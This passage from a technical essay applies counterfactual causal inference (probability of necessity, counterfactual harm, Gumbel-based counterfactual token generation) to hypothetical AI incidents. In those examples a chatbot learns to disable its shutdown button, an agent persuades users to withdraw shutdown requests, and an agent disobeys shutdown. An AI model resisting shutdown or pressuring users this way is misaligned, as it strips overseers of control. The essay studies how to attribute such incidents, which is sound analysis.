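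Suppose the developer retrains the chatbot at the end of each week on that week's episodes. If a request is imposed in only one episode, the chatbot shuts down in that episode, whichever week it falls in, because one request barely changes the training data. If requests are imposed in every episode, the chatbot always shuts down in the first week and never in the second, for an average of 50%. "The shutdown rate under do(H = 0)" could therefore mean either 100% or 50%.

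Randomised trials can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the developer wants to know whether drills teach the chatbot to disable its button. Half of users go into a drill group, where testers send requests in 20% of episodes. In all other episodes, users make requests 5% of the time. Requests therefore arrive in 24% of the drill group's episodes and 5% of the control group's. If both groups' data train one shared model, requests arrive in 14.5% of its training episodes, which is above one eighth, so it disables the button for everybody. The developer sees no difference between the groups and may conclude that drills have no effect. If each group had trained a separate model, only the drill group's would have disabled the button.

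*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that trials with this flaw are widespread in industry. They can mislead even if the policies stay fixed, because the features the policies rely on may still be updating from shared data. Keeping the two groups' data separate solves the problem, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) says this is often infeasible.

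Si instead trains on all the data, with weights based on a separate model's estimate of how likely each record is to have come from each group. For the control group's model in the drill example, an episode with a request would get a weight of about 0.34, and one without a request about 1.11. After weighting, 5% of episodes contain requests, as they would without drills. This recovers what Si calls the "global" effect, the difference between treating everyone throughout and treating no one, but not the effect of one extra request on a chatbot whose training stays the same.

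Armstrong and colleagues avoid this interference by treating the agent's whole life, including everything it learns, as a single episode. To test whether an agent's learning is riggable, a developer would then have to train many copies of the agent from scratch, each under a different policy.

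## Whether an agent changed the outcome of one past episode

A user asks an agent to shut down. The agent replies by describing the work that would go unfinished, and the user withdraws the request. Later in the same run, the agent causes damage, and an investigator wants to know whether the user would have withdrawn the request without that reply.

Let M = 1 if the agent sends the message and W = 1 if the user withdraws the request. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the quantity the investigator needs the "probability of necessity":

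PN = P(W(0) = 0 | M = 1, W = 1)

This is the probability that the user would have kept the request without the message, given that the agent sent it and the user withdrew the request. By consistency, W equals W(1) in such an episode, so the claim involves both W(1) and W(0) and is cross-world. A SWIG that sets M to 0 contains M and W(0), so it can express how many of the users who got the message would have withdrawn without it. Unlike the other three languages, it can't restrict this to users who did withdraw, because it doesn't contain W.

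### What a trial and the logs can establish

Suppose a developer tosses a coin in each episode to decide whether the agent sends the message. With it, 60% of users withdraw their requests, and without it 40% do. These are the percentages from the trial of chatbots A and B, which left open how the two outcomes pair up. Of every 100 users who get the message, 60 withdraw, and anywhere from none to 40 of these would have withdrawn anyway. In symbols:

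max(0, 0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≤ PN ≤ min(0.6, 1 − 0.4) / 0.6

The answer lies between one third and one. It is exactly one third under monotonicity, which here means that the message never makes anyone less likely to withdraw. This seemingly modest assumption gives the lowest figure the trial allows, which is the most convenient one for the developer.

The lower limit equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, here 60/40 or 1.5. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible. A relative risk above 2 guarantees that PN is above one half, the usual meaning of "more probable than not", but a relative risk of 1.5 doesn't show that PN is below one half. A court that dismissed the case because the relative risk was only 1.5 would be relying on monotonicity or on the burden of proof.

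These limits apply to an episode from the trial, where a coin decided whether the agent sent the message. In ordinary use the agent decides, and it may pick its targets. Tian and Pearl show that the trial alone then puts no limits on PN at all. Trial results and logs together do. They derive the limits by linear programming, a method that searches every combination of probabilities consistent with both sources. Here are two deployments of 1,000 episodes each, both consistent with the trial:

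| | Withdrew after the message | Withdrew without it | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment 1 | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 75% to 100% |
| Deployment 2 | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 12.5% to 37.5% |

According to the trial, 400 of each 1,000 users would withdraw without any message. In the first deployment, 300 of those 400 were among the users who got no message, which leaves only 100 among the 500 who got one. At least 300 of the 400 who withdrew after the message therefore did so because of it. In the second deployment, 350 of the 500 who got the message would have withdrawn anyway, so it caused at most 150 to withdraw. Comparing only the withdrawal rates in the logs would wrongly make the agent look much worse in the second deployment (80% with the message, 10% without) than in the first (80% with, 60% without).

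Combined data can also refute monotonicity. In the first deployment, 700 users withdrew, but only 600 would have withdrawn if everyone had received the message, so some users must have withdrawn only because they didn't receive it. The second deployment passes this test, and if monotonicity holds there, PN is exactly 12.5%. All of this assumes that the trial and the deployment draw on the same population of users.

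Knowing more about users also narrows the range for PN, as *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) shows for medical patients. Suppose that half the users in the trial are new and half are experienced. The message raises withdrawals from 20% to 90% among new users, but lowers them from 60% to 30% among experienced ones, who recognise the pressure. The overall rates are still 60% with the message and 40% without it. For a new user who withdrew after the message, PN is between 78% and 89%. Even if nobody recorded whether the user was new or experienced, the range for a trial episode shrinks from 33–100% to 58–92%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this approach to cases where researchers know only part of the causal graph.

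### One number from a twin network

A twin network applied to an episode from the same trial returns a single number, which depends on the equation for W. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything else about the user:

| Equation for the user's decision | PN |
|---|---|
| Withdraw if U is below 0.6 with the message, or below 0.4 without it | 0.33 |
| Withdraw according to two unrelated numbers, one for each case | 0.60 |
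| Withdraw if U is below 0.6 with the message, or at least 0.6 without it | 1.00 |

In the first row, the withdrawal shows that U is below 0.6, and in a third of that range the user would have held out without the message. In the last row, the user would have held out across the whole range. All three models have the same causal graph and fit the trial perfectly. The twin network's calculation is correct for each model, but the modeller's choice of equation determines the answer.

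A regression with one noise term per user, like the first model in De Lara's drug example, makes this choice automatically and gives 0.33. An investigator who reports that number should include the equation or give the range.

### Harm as a difference between two worlds

Some researchers want agents to use such quantities when they act. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it doesn't kill anyone who would have lived without it.

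Their definition compares an action with a default, such as giving no treatment. The harm in an episode is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, or zero if they would not have been. Benefit is the same comparison in the other direction:

| | Survive | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

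Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average utility, here 30 percentage points for both treatments. An agent that maximises average utility is therefore indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues instead have it maximise U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's "harm aversion". If λ is above zero, the agent prefers treatment 1.

The definition suits the shutdown case well. If withdrawing the request lowers the user's utility by 1 and the default is to send no message, the message's expected harm equals the share of users who withdraw only because of it. Based on the trial, that share is between 20% and 60%.

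The same difficulty arises with the two treatments. A trial of either would show 80% survival, against 50% without treatment, which is consistent with any amount of harm from 0% to 20%. An autopsy might show that treatment 2 killed a patient, but not that the patient would have survived the disease. The 10% figure comes from a model in which the drug kills patients at the same rate whether or not they would have survived the disease.

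Richens and colleagues prove that this information is necessary for their purpose. If an objective depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, and the user cares enough about outcomes, then some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less harm. Retraining the agent in the new conditions doesn't help. An agent that maximises U − λh avoids the problem, but only if it knows the SCM for the new conditions, which the data it could retrain on don't contain either. The theorem is therefore as much a reason for caution about their proposal as an argument for it. However, Richens and colleagues also describe how to calculate upper limits on harm when the SCM is unknown.

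Sometimes, though, the counterfactual outcome can be worked out from what is observed. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, however strong the penalty, and may cancel the investment instead. The harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return. As long as the assistant's trades are too small to move the market, anyone can look up the market's return and work out what her original investment would have earned. This is possible because the exogenous variable is visible and the assistant's action doesn't affect it, whereas a user's state of mind is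 not visible in this way.

Their main application falls between these cases. They took a published model of how symptoms respond to the drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the usual optimum cut harm by 90% while losing 2% of the benefit. The model gives each patient the same noise term at every dose, so the noise cancels when they compare two doses. A model with a separate noise term for each dose would predict the same trial data but estimate more harm.

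*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival to Richens and colleagues' definition that measures outcomes against a default level of utility instead of a default action. It still requires the cross-world comparison, because it depends on what would have happened under other actions.

### Deciding without the second world

Dawid and Senn consider the whole approach "dangerously misguided". In their main example, 49% of patients in a trial recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. A doctor who wants the most recoveries should treat everyone. The trial shows only that the treatment causes between 28% and 49% of patients to recover and prevents between 0% and 21% from recovering. Suppose a policymaker counts a harm as two and a half times as important as a benefit. If the treatment harms 21% of patients, the policymaker withholds it, and recoveries fall from 49% to 21%. Dawid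 and Senn find it hard to call that ethical.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, also object on grounds of accountability. Almost no patient learns whether treatment harmed them in the counterfactual sense, so nobody can directly observe how well a policy based on such harm has worked. They instead offer an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment harms a patient if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. They also reinterpret the "but for" test in American malpractice law. If liability requires certainty that the patient would have been fine without the treatment, then everyone like this patient must do badly with treatment and well without it. Each of these two conditions is a single-world claim. This reinterpretation works only when the law requires certainty, because a "more probable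 than not" standard brings back the range from one third to one.

In defence, Mueller and Pearl argue in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) that trials and records of ordinary use can together reveal effects on individuals that neither reveals alone. They imagine a drug trial in which 10% of patients die, while nobody dies when patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The drug must affect some patients, because otherwise letting them choose could not have prevented those deaths. In a more detailed example, the trial results for men match Dawid and Senn's figures, and adding records of ordinary use raises the lower limit on the share of men harmed from 0% to 21%. They say an analysis based only on interventions would have missed this harm.

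Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) answers that the comparison is unfair, because only one side used the records. The records show what each patient would have chosen, which is the natural value that a SWIG keeps apart from the imposed one. Splitting the men by that choice gives:

| | Share of men | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
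|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Would not choose it | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The recovery rate is 49% when everyone is treated, 21% when no one is, and 70% when each man follows his own inclination. Finding this last policy requires no cross-world quantity. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two analyses detect harm in exactly the same cases whenever researchers can properly combine the two sources of data.

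That theorem covers whether the data prove that any harm occurs, but not how much occurs or in which episodes. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that Dawid and Senn's decision rule is the special case of the harm-averse rule in which λ is zero, so part of the dispute is about values. Their ethical objection also doesn't apply to the choice between treatments 1 and 2, which save the same number of people.

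The critics seem to be right about a company deciding whether its agent may send the message at all. The company needs only withdrawal rates, split by whatever it knows about its users and by when the agent would have chosen to send the message. The investigator can't switch to that question, because the episode she is investigating is over. Dawid's own formalism can't express her question. Richardson and Robins explain that it describes each intervention by its own distribution and doesn't require those distributions to share a probability space, so W(0) and W(1) need not have a joint distribution.

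In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), Beckers looks for a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that the variable that fixes both of a person's potential outcomes in advance may correspond to nothing real. He argues that if a model includes every real cause and some chance remains, the potential outcomes are independent given those causes. For the user this would give 0.60, the middle row of the twin network's table, but only if the message were the sole cause of the decision. Moods, deadlines and past experience also matter, and nobody has a complete list of the causes. Beckers considers a complete list realistic mainly for systems that people have built, including computer programs.

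### Rerunning the agent

Suppose the investigator now asks about the agent instead of the user. The agent obeys shutdown requests in 90% of runs under prompt A and 70% under prompt B. In the incident, it was running under prompt B and disobeyed. The probability that it would have obeyed under prompt A is again a probability of necessity, with the prompt as the cause.

The user can pass through each mechanism at most once, as Raghavan and Bareinboim's rule requires, but the agent is software, so an engineer can rerun it from a saved state.

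A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure, the sampler, uses random numbers to pick one. A deterministic formula generates these numbers from a starting value, the seed. The same seed and prompt give the same text if the rest of the system also repeats exactly. If the prompt changes, the engineer has to decide what it means to keep the randomness the same.

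Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, turn the sampler into an SCM. For each token, the sampler draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. To generate a counterfactual, they change the prompt and keep the Gumbel numbers. For example, suppose token A had a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the sampler picked A. If the new prompt raises A's probability to 0.7, the sampler is certain to pick A again. Chatzi and colleagues call this property "counterfactual stability", which means that the sampler picks the same token unless the new prompt raises another token's probability relative to it.

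Logs often contain the text a model generated but not the random noise used to sample it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2024) draws a set of Gumbel numbers that could have produced the text, intervenes on the model, and regenerates the text with the same numbers. These are the three steps of a twin network calculation.

The answer for the disobedient run depends on how the two runs share their randomness:

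| How the agent uses its random numbers | Chance that it would have obeyed under prompt A |
|---|---|
| One shared number: obey if it is below 0.9 under A, or below 0.7 under B | 0.67 |
| A fresh number for each run | 0.90 |
| One shared number: obey if it is below 0.9 under A, or at least 0.3 under B | 1.00 |

If the agent can only obey or disobey, Gumbel noise gives a probability of 0.67 that it would have obeyed under prompt A. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this method always makes the observed token more likely in the counterfactual. Here it raises the chance of disobedience under prompt A from 10% to 33%.

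An ordinary sampler can produce the result in the last row. A common method lays the possible tokens end to end, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one on which a random number falls. Suppose that each reply is a single token. Under prompt A the agent replies "stop" 90% of the time and "later" 10%, and under prompt B it replies "stop" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. If the vocabulary lists them as "no", "later", "stop", a run that gave "no" under B would have given "stop" under A with probability 0.67. If the order is "no", "stop", "later", the probability is 1.00. With Gumbel noise, where the order doesn't matter, it is about 0.84.

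Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for 0.90. He says the shared-noise methods rest on an ambiguous idea of what a language model is. Read literally, the model includes the sampler it actually runs on, so replacing that with a Gumbel sampler changes the model. Its designers, however, intend the model to be a set of probabilities, with the random-number formula as an implementation detail. On this second reading, we find out what the agent might have done under prompt A by running it again under prompt A. This also works for commercial models whose samplers outsiders can't inspect.

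Beckers accepts that a preference for similar outputs is useful for some purposes, such as comparing systems with fewer runs. The average difference between prompts A and B is 20 percentage points however the runs are paired, so sharing the noise can't bias it. With the pairing in the first row of the table, an evaluator would need only about half as many pairs of runs as with fresh numbers to get the same precision. But the same preference makes it harder to find a small change to a prompt that would have produced a very different reply.

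### When a fixed sampler settles the question

If the company logged the seed, the sampler's code and the exact version of the model, then what the program would have written under prompt A with the same random numbers is determined, and the engineer can run it to get a yes-or-no answer. The program also determines the pairing, so the engineer doesn't have to assume one.

The fact can be fragile. If the new reply has one extra token early on, every later random number is used to pick a different word than before. An extra space in prompt A could have the same effect. An investigator who wants to blame prompt B rather than chance should repeat the run with many seeds, which again gives her the rates of 90% and 70%.

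Fixing the sampler hides a choice in only two cases. The first is when the company didn't log the seed and the investigator assumes a sampler to reconstruct the noise. If the investigator assumes Gumbel noise but the agent ran on another sampler, they answer the question for a different program. The second is when a developer uses such a figure to show that one design is safer than another, since reordering the vocabulary could move the figure from 0.67 to 1.00 without changing how often the agent obeys.

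Some conclusions hold for every sampler. The rates alone imply that the agent would have obeyed under prompt A in at least two thirds of the runs where it disobeyed under prompt B. If it always obeyed under prompt A, that share would be 1.00. At a "temperature" of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so there is no sampling noise and the choice of sampler does not matter.

Even with complete logs, the company can rerun the agent but not the user. Suppose a rerun shows that under another prompt the agent would have shut down without sending its message. It is still uncertain whether the user would then have stood by the request. If the episode came from the trial, the probability is anywhere from one third to one. The company could replace the user with a second language model and rerun both sides of the conversation from saved seeds. That would give a definite answer about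 the simulated user, but the answer would depend partly on the simulator's sampler.
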